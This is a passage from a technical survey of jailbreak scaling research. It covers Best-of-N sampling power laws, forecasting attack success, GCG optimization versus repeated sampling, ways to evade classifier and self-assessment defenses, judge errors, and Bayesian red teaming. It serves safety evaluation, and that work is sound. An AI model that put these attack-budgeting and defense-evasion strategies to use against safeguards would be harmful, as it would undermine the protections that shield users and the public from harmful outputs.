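Real test sets lie between these extremes, and a convenient way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α − 1), so a smaller α means a larger concentration of very hard behaviors. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the expected share of behaviors still unbroken after k attempts:

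E[(1 − p)^k] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ C·k^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) does not depend on k. The approximation holds for large k and is a power law with exponent α.

This result arises because, after k attempts, the attack has probably broken most behaviors with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of behaviors with p below 1/k. Under a Beta distribution, that share is proportional to (1/k)^α when k is large.

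The table compares the two extreme test sets with a third that follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 29.7, which also has a mean of 1%.

| Attempts per behavior | ASR if every p is 1% | ASR if p follows the Beta distribution | ASR if 1% always succeed and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66% | 1% |
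| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1% |

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), so only the hardest behaviors shape the curve at large N. This explains an exception in the original data, where the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every behavior on that model within the budget, so no group of nearly unbreakable behaviors slowed the average down.

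The exponent therefore depends partly on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty. Removing the hardest tenth of the behaviors would change the curve even if the target stayed the same.

### Extrapolating from 100 attempts

Small samples can give badly wrong predictions of success at large N for hard behaviors. The obvious method is to measure each behavior's per-attempt success rate, p, in a small sample and compute 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true p is 0.3%, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts all fail, which makes the estimate of p zero. The predicted chance of success is then zero for any N, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 95%.

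Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts of all the behaviors together. They then start from the success rate measured at n attempts and extend it to N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of behaviors and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Using 100 attempts per behavior, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

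They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations did worse on the first attempt than a language model trained to write attack text, but they overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random variations had succeeded on 93% of behaviors and the trained model on 75%. The trained model's attempts were better on average, but it left more behaviors without a single success. Comparing the attacks on one response per behavior would therefore have favored the one that does worse over many attempts.

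### Is it really a power law?

Two papers from 2026 challenge the power law at large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the shape of the curve. If even the safest behaviors keep some minimum chance of failing on each attempt, the unbroken share eventually falls as

C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The first factor after the constant is the power law. The second is exponential and depends on the minimum chance p_min through μ = −log(1 − p_min). When p_min is zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. In the experiments, adding optimized attack text to the prompt made the unbroken share fall much faster than a power law on Llama-3.2-3B. On GPT-4.5, a stronger model, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

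*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a different explanation for the exponential part. Any finite test set has a hardest behavior. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break all the others, that behavior determines the average, and the curve for a single behavior is always exponential. Biroli attacked small open models with 400 behaviors, then recalculated the curve for random subsets. The exponential part began later for larger subsets, as expected if it came from the size of the test set. However, these attacks used random noise, and Halder and colleagues saw the effect with optimized text, so a strong attack could still keep p above a real minimum.

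Biroli also found no clean power law before the exponential part began. The local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given N) rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 between N = 100 and N = 1,000, without leveling off. Because the exponent rises, a power law fitted at small N will underestimate success at large N. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues also underestimated success on models with high success rates.

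To explain the drift, Biroli borrowed a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. The probability that one answer is a jailbreak is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

The barrier A is the behavior's baseline safety, H is a second barrier that varies randomly between variations, and T is the target's temperature. Five parameters describe how both barriers vary across behaviors. Under this model, behaviors' average success rates roughly follow a log-normal distribution instead of a Beta distribution. The log-normal has fewer extremely hard behaviors, so the curve keeps getting steeper.

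Biroli fitted the model to attacks with up to 100 variations and compared the model's forecasts with results up to N = 10,000. On two Qwen models, the forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from a Beta fit were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The practical difference is smaller than these factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts diverged only after the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, where even a factor of two barely changes the ASR.

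The evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The main judge was also unreliable. In a blind check, people found that only 14% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, which changed the fitted numbers, but the forecasts remained accurate.

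### New variations or repeated ones

An attacker with a fixed number of queries can send many variations once each or fewer variations several times. As a hypothetical example, suppose one variation in ten succeeds 30% of the time and the others never work. With 100 queries, the attacker's chance of at least one success is:

| Variations × answers to each | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 95% |
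| 50 × 2 | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 64% |
| 1 × 100 | 10% |

If variations are drawn independently, sending new ones is never worse than repeating old ones for the same number of queries, because repeated answers all depend on how effective a single variation is. In Biroli's model, though, another answer to the same variation helps almost as much as a new variation until the number of answers approaches e raised to the average of A. For the five models in the study, that is between about 2 and 15 answers.

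Sampling another answer to the same variation is therefore worthwhile only if creating a new variation takes more compute than generating another answer, for instance because a language model has to write the variation. Random character changes take almost no compute, so Best-of-N does better to sample one answer per variation.

### When N queries are not N attempts

All these calculations assume that the N queries are different attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one of their own pipelines broke this assumption. The attack always produced the same prompt for a given behavior, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 queries repeated one attempt, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed them. The fault was hard to notice because every recorded answer really came from the model. The team raised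 the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses among the N queries for each behavior, taking the median over behaviors and dividing it by N. After the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio doesn't always mean a fault, because a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same stock refusal every time. A model can also phrase the same refusal in many ways, so a high ratio isn't conclusive either.

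What counts as a different attempt also depends on the defense. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, repeating that prompt gives no new chance of getting past it. Zhang and colleagues put such a classifier in front of Llama-3.1-8B and sent 100 queries for each of 100 behaviors. The attack succeeded on 13 behaviors when they used one fixed prompt per behavior, and on 57 when they reworded the request for each query and kept the rest of the attack the same.

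They then replaced the classifier with a defense that prompts the target to assess the request before answering. The fixed prompt succeeded on 67 behaviors and the reworded ones on 74, a difference that could be due to chance. With this defense, the safety verdict is part of the target's random output, so even an unchanged prompt gets a new verdict each time.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the success rate of individual queries can be misleading. On Gemma-2-9B, the self-assessment defense stopped 99.8% of queries and the classifier stopped 95.6%. But with 100 queries per behavior, attacks succeeded on 12 behaviors under self-assessment and 10 under the classifier. The sample is too small to rank the two defenses, but self-assessment was not much safer against a persistent attacker, even though it let through far fewer queries.

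About 23 of 10,000 queries got past the self-assessment defense, spread over 12 behaviors. About 440 got past the classifier, but all within 10 behaviors. If each query had been equally likely to succeed, the attacks would have broken about 21 behaviors against the self-assessment defense and 99 against the classifier.

### Better starting points and feedback

Best-of-N does not use earlier results to choose later variations, and it is not clear that doing so would help much. Hughes and colleagues looked for features that distinguished successful variations from failed ones and found no significant pattern. If a success doesn't help predict which variation will work next, the only advantage of a sequential attack is that it can stop early.

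Biroli's results suggest that there is some pattern to which variations of a request work. A simple statistical model that used the target's internal state explained 69% of the variance in how well different variations of the same request worked. The pattern may be hard to find for an attacker who sees only the target's answers and has no access to that state.

A better starting point can replace a large number of samples. If a change to the prompt multiplies every small success probability by c, the attacker needs about N/c attempts instead of N, because

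(1 − cp)^(N/c) ≈ e^(−pN) ≈ (1 − p)^N

Hughes and colleagues found a gain of this kind when they put a fixed prefix before each request and varied both. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaching a 74% success rate took 274 samples instead of 6,000, about 22 times fewer. The prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of behaviors.

The 274 samples do not include the work of making the prefix. For Claude, the team built it from jailbroken answers that earlier Best-of-N runs had produced on other requests. For other models, they used a version of PAIR that refined a single prefix over up to 30 rounds, testing it on four requests at a time. Both methods use earlier results to improve later queries. This learning happens before the main search, and all 159 behaviors share the prefix, so the final stage can still run as one large batch.

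Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect against the self-assessment defense on Llama-3.1-8B. One hundred random character variations broke 3% of behaviors. A different fixed prompt, sent 100 times, broke 67%, although only 4.7% of its individual queries succeeded. Under a stricter standard that required operationally useful details, that prompt broke 24%. Taking more samples of the weaker attack would have helped much less than switching to the better prompt.

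Feedback can also guide the random sampling. In *Babel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first sends a small batch of random variations, then counts the refusals and harmless answers to decide whether to change the distribution it samples from. Once the distribution looks suitable, the attacker draws a larger sample and narrows the range as more answers arrive. This attack succeeded on 83% of 300 HarmBench behaviors against GPT-4o, with about 40 queries on average. Best-of-N reached 50% with up to 100 queries in its original experiment. Babel also places the request inside a different kind of prompt, and the two teams used different sets of behaviors, so feedback may account for only part of the improvement.

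## Dividing compute between prompt optimization and repeated sampling

An attacker can use compute to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to it. Improvement is sequential, while answers can all be sampled at the same time. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at equal compute and concluded that most attacks of this kind sample far too few answers, and that many hardly improve their prompts.

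### How GCG searches

The clearest case of prompt optimization is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to the request and edits it one token at a time. It needs access to the target's internals. It measures progress by a loss, which is lower the more likely the target is to begin its answer by agreeing. Each step works as follows:

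1. The program uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist 256 promising replacements for each token.
2. It draws 512 candidates at random, each with one token replaced.
3. It computes the exact loss of all 512 in parallel.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and discards the others.

GCG runs 500 steps in sequence by default and scores a batch of candidates at each step. Chao and colleagues counted every scored candidate as a query, which gives about 256,000 queries per behavior. They timed a run at 1.8 hours, compared with 34 seconds for PAIR. However, the target model doesn't generate an answer to any of these candidates. Standard GCG samples a single answer after the last step, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute.

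Scoring the candidates takes most of the remaining compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that changing the amount of compute assumed for the gradient calculation changed the total by only about 1% on large models, even with 128 candidates per step.

The choice of candidates matters as well as their number. AutoPrompt, an older method, scores as many candidates per step as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

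### The exchange rate between steps and answers

Beyer and colleagues describe an attack by its number of optimization steps, T, and a list of sample counts, n = (n₁, …, n_T), where n_t is the number of answers drawn from the prompt at step t. The attack succeeds if the judge scores any of these answers as harmful. The attacker chooses T and n to do as much harm as possible within a budget:

Σ_t (cost of step t + n_t × cost of one answer) ≤ budget

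Standard GCG has n = (0, …, 0, 1) and uses nearly all its compute on optimization steps. Best-of-N has n = (1, …, 1), but its prompts are random variations that take almost no compute to make, so nearly all its compute goes to sampling answers.

Since there are too many possible lists to test, Beyer and colleagues compared three schedules. With 250 steps and 50 answers, for example, they would work like this:

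- **Optimize then sample:** draw all 50 answers from the final prompt.
- **Uniform:** draw one answer from every fifth prompt.
- **Block:** draw ten answers from each of the last five prompts.

The added answers never influence the optimization. An attacker could therefore finish optimizing first and then draw all 50 in one batch.

On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes about as much compute as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens each, so 250 steps take about as much as 23,000 answers. Skipping three of those steps would free enough compute for more than 200 extra answers.

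A simple rule shows when another step is worth its cost. Suppose the remaining budget would buy n answers, each with a small success probability p, and a step costs as much as c answers. The chance of at least one success depends on n times p. Taking the step leaves n − c answers, so it pays only if

p_new / p_old > n / (n − c)

For GCG, with c = 92, a step has to raise p by 85% to match repeated sampling if the attacker could otherwise draw 200 answers. The required increase falls to 10% with 1,000 answers and about 1% with 10,000. Optimization is therefore worthwhile only when the compute budget allows a large number of answers.

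### What more answers gained

Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four models, using the first 100 HarmBench behaviors. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B were ordinary chat models, while the other two had extra defenses. A version of Llama 3 8B used Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense in place of harmful text. A "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B was trained to go back to refusing even after it had begun to comply.

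They ran each attack in its usual form, saved every intermediate prompt, and sampled many answers to each. The StrongREJECT judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), estimated from the numbers of parameters and tokens.

Drawing more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute and matched the success rate of the standard attacks with as little as a hundredth of the compute. Taking fewer optimization steps and drawing 100 to 200 answers matched the harm from a standard attack with the least compute. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was at or near 500, the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

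The table shows success rates for an ordinary target and a hardened one, with one answer and with 50. REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that also uses a judge's scores during optimization. AutoDAN evolves prompts from handwritten templates, and BEAST builds up a string of added tokens.

| Attack | Cost of one step, in answers | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 answer → 50 | Llama 2 7B (deeply aligned), 1 answer → 50 |
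|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 322 | 71% → 96% | 1% → 4% |
| BEAST | 45 | 21% → 52% | 0% → 4% |
| PAIR | 35 | 12% → 36% | 2% → 12% |
| GCG | 92 | 32% → 65% | 6% → 37% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 37% → 68% | 12% → 54% |

The gain comes from the number of answers, not from the added randomness. A single random answer succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the target's most likely answer, and the difference could be due to chance.

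Sampling more answers can also change which model looks safer. Under GCG with one answer, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful response on 25% of behaviors and Llama 3.1 8B on 32%. With 50 answers, the rates were 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

The three schedules did about equally well on average. The uniform schedule samples most of its answers from earlier prompts, so it should have done clearly worse if the last prompts were much better than the early ones. The prompts may not have improved much, or the uniform schedule may have made up for weaker prompts by using more varied ones.

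### How much the prompts improve

Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt at each step with the first one, sampling 50 answers from each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently across the targets. AutoDAN's prompts improved only on the model with Circuit Breakers. On the two ordinary models, its handwritten templates were already so effective at the first step that they left little room for improvement. BEAST improved only on Llama 3.1 8B. For AutoDAN and BEAST, most of the sequential steps added little beyond what the attacker could have gotten by sampling from an early prompt.

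PAIR's prompts improved somewhat by success rate, but the share of refusals hardly changed. The test used PAIR in an unusual form, a single stream of 20 steps. The attacker model was Vicuna-13B, which Chao and colleagues had found weaker than their usual choice, Mixtral (78% success against 88%). The result is consistent with their finding that long streams stop improving, but it is weak evidence about the two refinement steps in PAIR's default setup.

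GCG's steps help mainly by making refusals rarer. The answers fell roughly into three groups: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. Refusals declined over a GCG run, but an answer that complied was no more likely to be harmful at the end than at the start, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2. GCG rewards only an agreeable opening, but REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful content, showed nearly the same pattern, and Beyer and colleagues could not explain why.

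Their separate tests of GCG and of plain requests show what the steps add on each target. The costs in the first row are approximate. The GCG results come from a different comparison than those in the table above, so they differ somewhat.

| | Plain request, 1,000 answers | GCG, 5 steps, 50 answers | GCG, 250 steps, 1 answer | GCG, 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in answers | 1,000 | 510 | 23,000 | 23,050 |
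| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers | 9% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 9% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

On all four targets, repeating the plain request 1,000 times beat a full GCG run with one sampled answer, using about a twenty-third of the compute. The last column shows that optimization can still help a lot once the attacker samples enough answers. On the deeply aligned Llama 2, increasing the number of optimization steps from five to 250 raised the success rate from 4% to 52%.

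The compute used for the full GCG run could instead generate about 23,000 answers to plain requests. Increasing the number of plain answers from 100 to 1,000 raised the success rate by 17 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and by five on the deeply aligned Llama 2. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, 23,000 answers would give a success rate of about 84% on Llama 3.1 8B and 16% on Llama 2. By this rough estimate, 250 GCG steps do no better than plain repetition on Llama 3.1 8B, but they more than triple the success rate on Llama 2.

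How much a step adds also depends on what it optimizes. Beyer and colleagues changed GCG's goal to making the first word of the answer as unpredictable as possible. After five steps and 50 sampled answers, this succeeded on 64% of behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B, against 46% for the usual goal. After 250 steps, the new goal looked worse with one answer (29% against 37%) and slightly better with 50 (84% against 79%). The new goal suits an attacker who plans to sample many answers, because a wide spread of answers is more likely to include a harmful one.

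### Judge errors

Drawing more answers also gives the judge more chances to mistake a harmless one for a success. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. They report that 59% of the flagged answers were harmful in tests that drew a single answer, and 54% were harmful in runs that drew many answers and had only one flagged.

After correction for the judge's errors, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65% to 62% with 50 answers and from 32% to 25% with one. The rate with 50 answers fell less because most successful runs had several flagged answers, and only one needs to be real. This reasoning works best if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same behavior, five flagged answers are little more evidence of a real success than one. The published numbers are also not quite consistent, because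 the reported precision of 59% would have reduced the 32% to 19%, while the corrected figure of 25% implies a precision of about 79%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found much larger errors. People checked 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged and rated 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest after it.

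The same study found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed flat during optimization. This result covers only flagged answers, so it can't show whether refusals became rarer. But it supports the finding that optimization makes the target comply more often without making its compliant answers more harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per behavior before counting a success. A tester who follows this advice can use some of the overshoot from a large batch, because the answers that arrive with the first success help confirm it.

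### Choosing the split in advance

Beyer and colleagues chose their schedules after collecting the data. For each budget, they could pick the combination of steps and answers that had worked best on those 100 behaviors, while a real attacker would have to guess it. This probably exaggerates the gain at the best points. It affects the overall conclusion less, because all three fixed schedules far outperformed a single answer.

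Standard GCG is also a weak baseline because it never checks whether its current prompt works. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that GCG often finds its best string early in the run and that the string with the lowest loss may still fail. Some of the hundredfold saving therefore comes from stopping the optimization earlier. An attacker could get part of that saving by testing a few intermediate prompts once each.

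None of the schedules adapts to the behavior. An attacker could first draw 1,000 answers to each plain request, then run GCG only on the behaviors where all of them failed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage would succeed on about 61% of behaviors, leaving 39% for GCG. The average compute per behavior would be at most 1,000 + 0.39 × 23,050, or about 10,000 answers' worth. That is less than half the compute needed to run GCG on every behavior, and the success rate should be at least as high. The attacker would need to check the results only once, between the two stages.

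Even when optimization helps, its steps can be split among several shorter runs. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept GCG's total at 500 steps but divided them into ten runs of 30 steps, followed by 50 more steps for each of the four most promising results, so the longest chain was 80 steps. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 44% to 79%, and the search time fell from 471 minutes to 195.

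However, they also changed the rule for choosing among the results. When they used the new rule for only one of the two choices, the success rate was 55% or 65%, depending on which choice, so much of the gain came from better selection. Results often peaked at around ten runs. These numbers need some caution because the standard deviations in one appendix table are labeled as placeholders.

Feedback can also improve the sampling itself. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a method that starts with random answers, then searches the target's possible continuations, following the more promising ones. With the same number of tokens, it found jailbreaks for 7.0% of behaviors on Llama 2 7B, nearly double the 3.9% found by random sampling. On Vicuna 7B, an easier target, the gain was similar in percentage points, from 91.4% to 95.3%.

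### Other costs and larger models

Beyer and colleagues warn that a saving in FLOPs brings a matching saving in time only if the answers are generated in batches. With enough hardware, an attacker can draw 500 answers in one round, while 250 GCG steps always take 250 rounds.

Their compute figures also leave out the judge, which has to read every answer. A judge as large as the target would roughly double the compute per answer. A GCG step would then use about as much compute as 46 answers instead of 92. That still favors sampling on a small budget.

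An attacker who pays per query should divide the budget differently. A PAIR step takes as much compute as 35 answers, mostly because a second model has to write the new prompt, but it uses only one query to the target. Repeating the old prompt also uses one query, so refinement is worthwhile if it improves the prompt at all, though it takes more compute and time.

The four targets in the main experiment had between one and eight billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues also ran BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B, where sampling more answers again helped, but they tested no commercial models.

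Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, included GPT-5 in a comparison of five attacks that each hold a conversation with the target. They raised the limit from ten exchanges to 50, allowed restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack rose from 11% to 21%, while that of Crescendo rose only from 18% to 19%.

In a further experiment that swapped parts between the attacks, the part that writes the prompts made the most difference, and the part that repairs failed prompts made less. Repeated random runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as a set of strategies planned in advance. But of the five prompt writers, the best two took the target's replies into account as the conversation went on, while the other three wrote all their prompts beforehand. This suggests that feedback helped, though not how much,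 because the writers also differ in other ways.

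## Bayesian red teaming and the guarantees of batch Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the highest value of an unknown function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. The searcher fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to all the results so far and uses it to choose what to measure next. In red teaming, the function is the judge's score for a prompt, and a measurement is a query to the target. The surrogate pools results from all earlier rounds, whereas PAIR's streams don't share results and Best-of-N doesn't use past results at all. Mathematicians have also proved limits on how much batching can worsen the performance of this kind of search.

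### How Bayesian optimization chooses a query

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of any group of prompts as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which similar prompts have correlated scores. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the scores of x and x′ vary together. Before any queries, every prompt has the same predicted score, usually 0. After the searcher has observed scores y for some prompts, the prediction for a new prompt x has this mean and variance:

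μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the prompts already tried, K holds the kernel values among those prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise in each score, and I is the identity matrix. Only the formula for the mean includes the observed scores y, so the searcher can calculate how much a query will reduce its uncertainty before seeing the result. Most batch methods rely on this.

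An acquisition function turns the two numbers into a ranking of candidates. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat a reference score f⁺, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]

Suppose the searcher has tried one prompt, which scored 0.9, and that the prior standard deviation is 1 and the scores have no noise. With f⁺ = 0.9, three untried prompts would rank like this:

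| Correlation with the tried prompt | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The near-copy has the highest predicted score but almost no chance of scoring much above 0.9. The moderately similar prompt ranks first. The unrelated prompt's score is so uncertain that it also ranks above the near-copy.

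### Bayesian red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) applied the method to language models. Most jailbreak attacks fix a harmful request and look for a prompt that gets it fulfilled. Lee, Lee and colleagues instead looked for as many different prompts as possible that make the target produce something offensive. A classifier scored each exchange from −1 to 1, and they counted any score above 0 as a failure of the target.

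The standard version of Bayesian red teaming (BRT) searches a fixed pool of 63,000 to a million prompts, taken from dialogue datasets or generated by a language model. A pretrained model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the kernel compares these lists. The search begins with 50 random prompts. After that, it ranks the untried prompts by their expected improvement on

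f(u) − λ · SelfBLEU({u} ∪ failures so far)

where f(u) is the classifier's score for prompt u. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases the texts in a set share, so the second term penalizes prompts that resemble earlier successes. The program raises λ by 1% whenever the failures found so far are less diverse than required, and lowers it when they are comfortably diverse.

Lee and colleagues also changed the reference score. Ordinary expected improvement compares each candidate with the highest score so far, which would push the search toward ever more offensive answers. BRT caps the reference at 0, so a prompt can rate well without having to beat the most offensive answer already found.

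A second version can create prompts outside the pool by picking a promising prompt and replacing up to three of its words. It uses a second Gaussian process to predict which replacements will help.

Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot built before developers routinely trained models to refuse. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced a failure. The ranking in the third column uses only the offensiveness of the prompt, and the BRT variant in the fourth column also uses feedback from the target. The generators in the fifth column are language models that wrote new prompts after seeing, or training on, prompts that had caused failures.

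| Prompt pool | Random | Ranked by offensiveness | BRT with that score | Best generator | BRT with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1 million) | 0.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 39.1% |
| OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 41.9% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 16.4% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 13.9% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |

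On the Bloom pool, BRT with edits found about 7,800 failures and the best generator about 2,400. The generators also had the large advantage of learning which prompts cause failures from the target's answers to the entire pool. For Bloom, this required a million extra queries, which the table leaves out.

Comparing the third and fourth columns nearly isolates the value of feedback, because both methods choose from the same prompts and only one uses the target's answers. Feedback added 11 percentage points on the OPT-66B pool and nearly five on Bloom, but almost nothing on the other three. Those three pools are small, and the search may have been running out of failures to find. If 1.1% of the 116,000 ConvAI2 prompts cause a failure, as the random sample suggests, the pool holds about 1,300 of them, and both methods found 960. On the other two small pools, both methods also found between 70%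 and just over 80% of the estimated total.

Feedback helped far more when the prompt's own score was misleading. In a test with GPT-3 over 10,000 queries, ranking prompts by toxicity found fewer failures than choosing at random (24% against 34%). BRT used the same toxicity scores and reached 59%, because its surrogate could learn from the results that the scores predicted failures poorly.

Against two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each, standard BRT produced failure rates of 76% and 40%, compared with 36% and 11% for random choice. Simple ranking reached 85% on the first chatbot and matched standard BRT on the second. On the image model Stable Diffusion, BRT with edits reached 71%, compared with 6% for random prompts and 48% for the best generator.

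A search that maximizes a classifier's score can collect the classifier's mistakes. Lee and colleagues had people check 500 random test cases per method on the ConvAI2 pool. People agreed with the classifier on 58% of the cases it had flagged from BRT with edits, compared with 38% and 28% for two generators. The classifier was therefore wrong about many of the failures BRT found, but BRT had not exploited its errors more than the generators had.

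### Batches of ten

BRT sends its queries in batches of ten. To fill a batch, it takes the 200 prompts with the highest expected improvement and starts with the top one. It then repeatedly adds the prompt that maximizes the determinant of the batch's posterior covariance matrix. For two prompts with variance 1 and correlation ρ, that determinant is 1 − ρ², which is about 0.10 when ρ = 0.95 and 0.99 when ρ = 0.1. The rule therefore favors prompts that are weakly correlated with those already in the batch.

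Determinantal point processes are probability distributions that favor sets with large determinants. Lee and colleagues took this way of building batches from Kathuria, Deshpande and Kohli's *Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* (2016). Kathuria and colleagues wanted batches that explore uncertain regions while still concentrating on regions with high predicted values. BRT uses the predicted values only to select the top 200 prompts and to choose the first prompt in the batch. It fills the other nine places with whichever prompts add the most variety.

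Lee and colleagues used a batch size of ten in every experiment. Their ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, varied the weight on diversity. So their results can't show how much batching hurt performance, or whether batches of 100 would have done as well.

There is some reason to think that batches of ten work almost as well as sequential search in this setting. A run of 20,000 queries takes about 2,000 rounds, so the surrogate is never more than nine results out of date. BRT already leaves out many more results than that, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. It fits the surrogate to at most 1,000 past results, chosen to be far apart, which excludes 19,000 by the end of a run.

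Batching was meant to save the attacker's computing time. Choosing prompts one at a time would have required refitting the surrogate about ten times as often. Even with batching, a run on the ConvAI2 pool took three hours on one GPU, or 13 hours with edits.

### Choosing a batch before the answers arrive

The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the B candidates with the highest acquisition scores, but these are usually near-duplicates.

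Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, solved this by using the fact that the variance doesn't depend on the answers. Their algorithm, GP-BUCB, builds on a sequential rule that picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, meaning the predicted score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Within a batch, GP-BUCB holds the predicted scores fixed and updates only the standard deviations:

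next query = the x that maximizes μ_old(x) + √β · s_new(x)

Here μ_old comes from the last completed round, s_new also accounts for the queries already chosen for the current batch, and β controls how much the search explores. This is equivalent to assuming that every pending query has returned exactly its predicted score.

For example, suppose three prompts each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and √β is 2. Prompts 1 and 2 are near-copies with a correlation of 0.95 and predicted scores of 0.60 and 0.58. Prompt 3 is unrelated and has a predicted score of 0.30. The upper bounds are 1.60, 1.58 and 1.30, so ranking by upper bound would select the two near-copies for a batch of two. GP-BUCB selects prompt 1 and then recalculates the bounds. If the scores have no noise, the standard deviation of prompt 2 falls to 0.16 and its upper bound to 0.89, so GP-BUCB selects prompt 3 second.

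The algorithm also works if a tester keeps B queries running and starts a new one whenever an answer comes back, instead of waiting for the slowest query in each batch. The same analysis covers both schedules.

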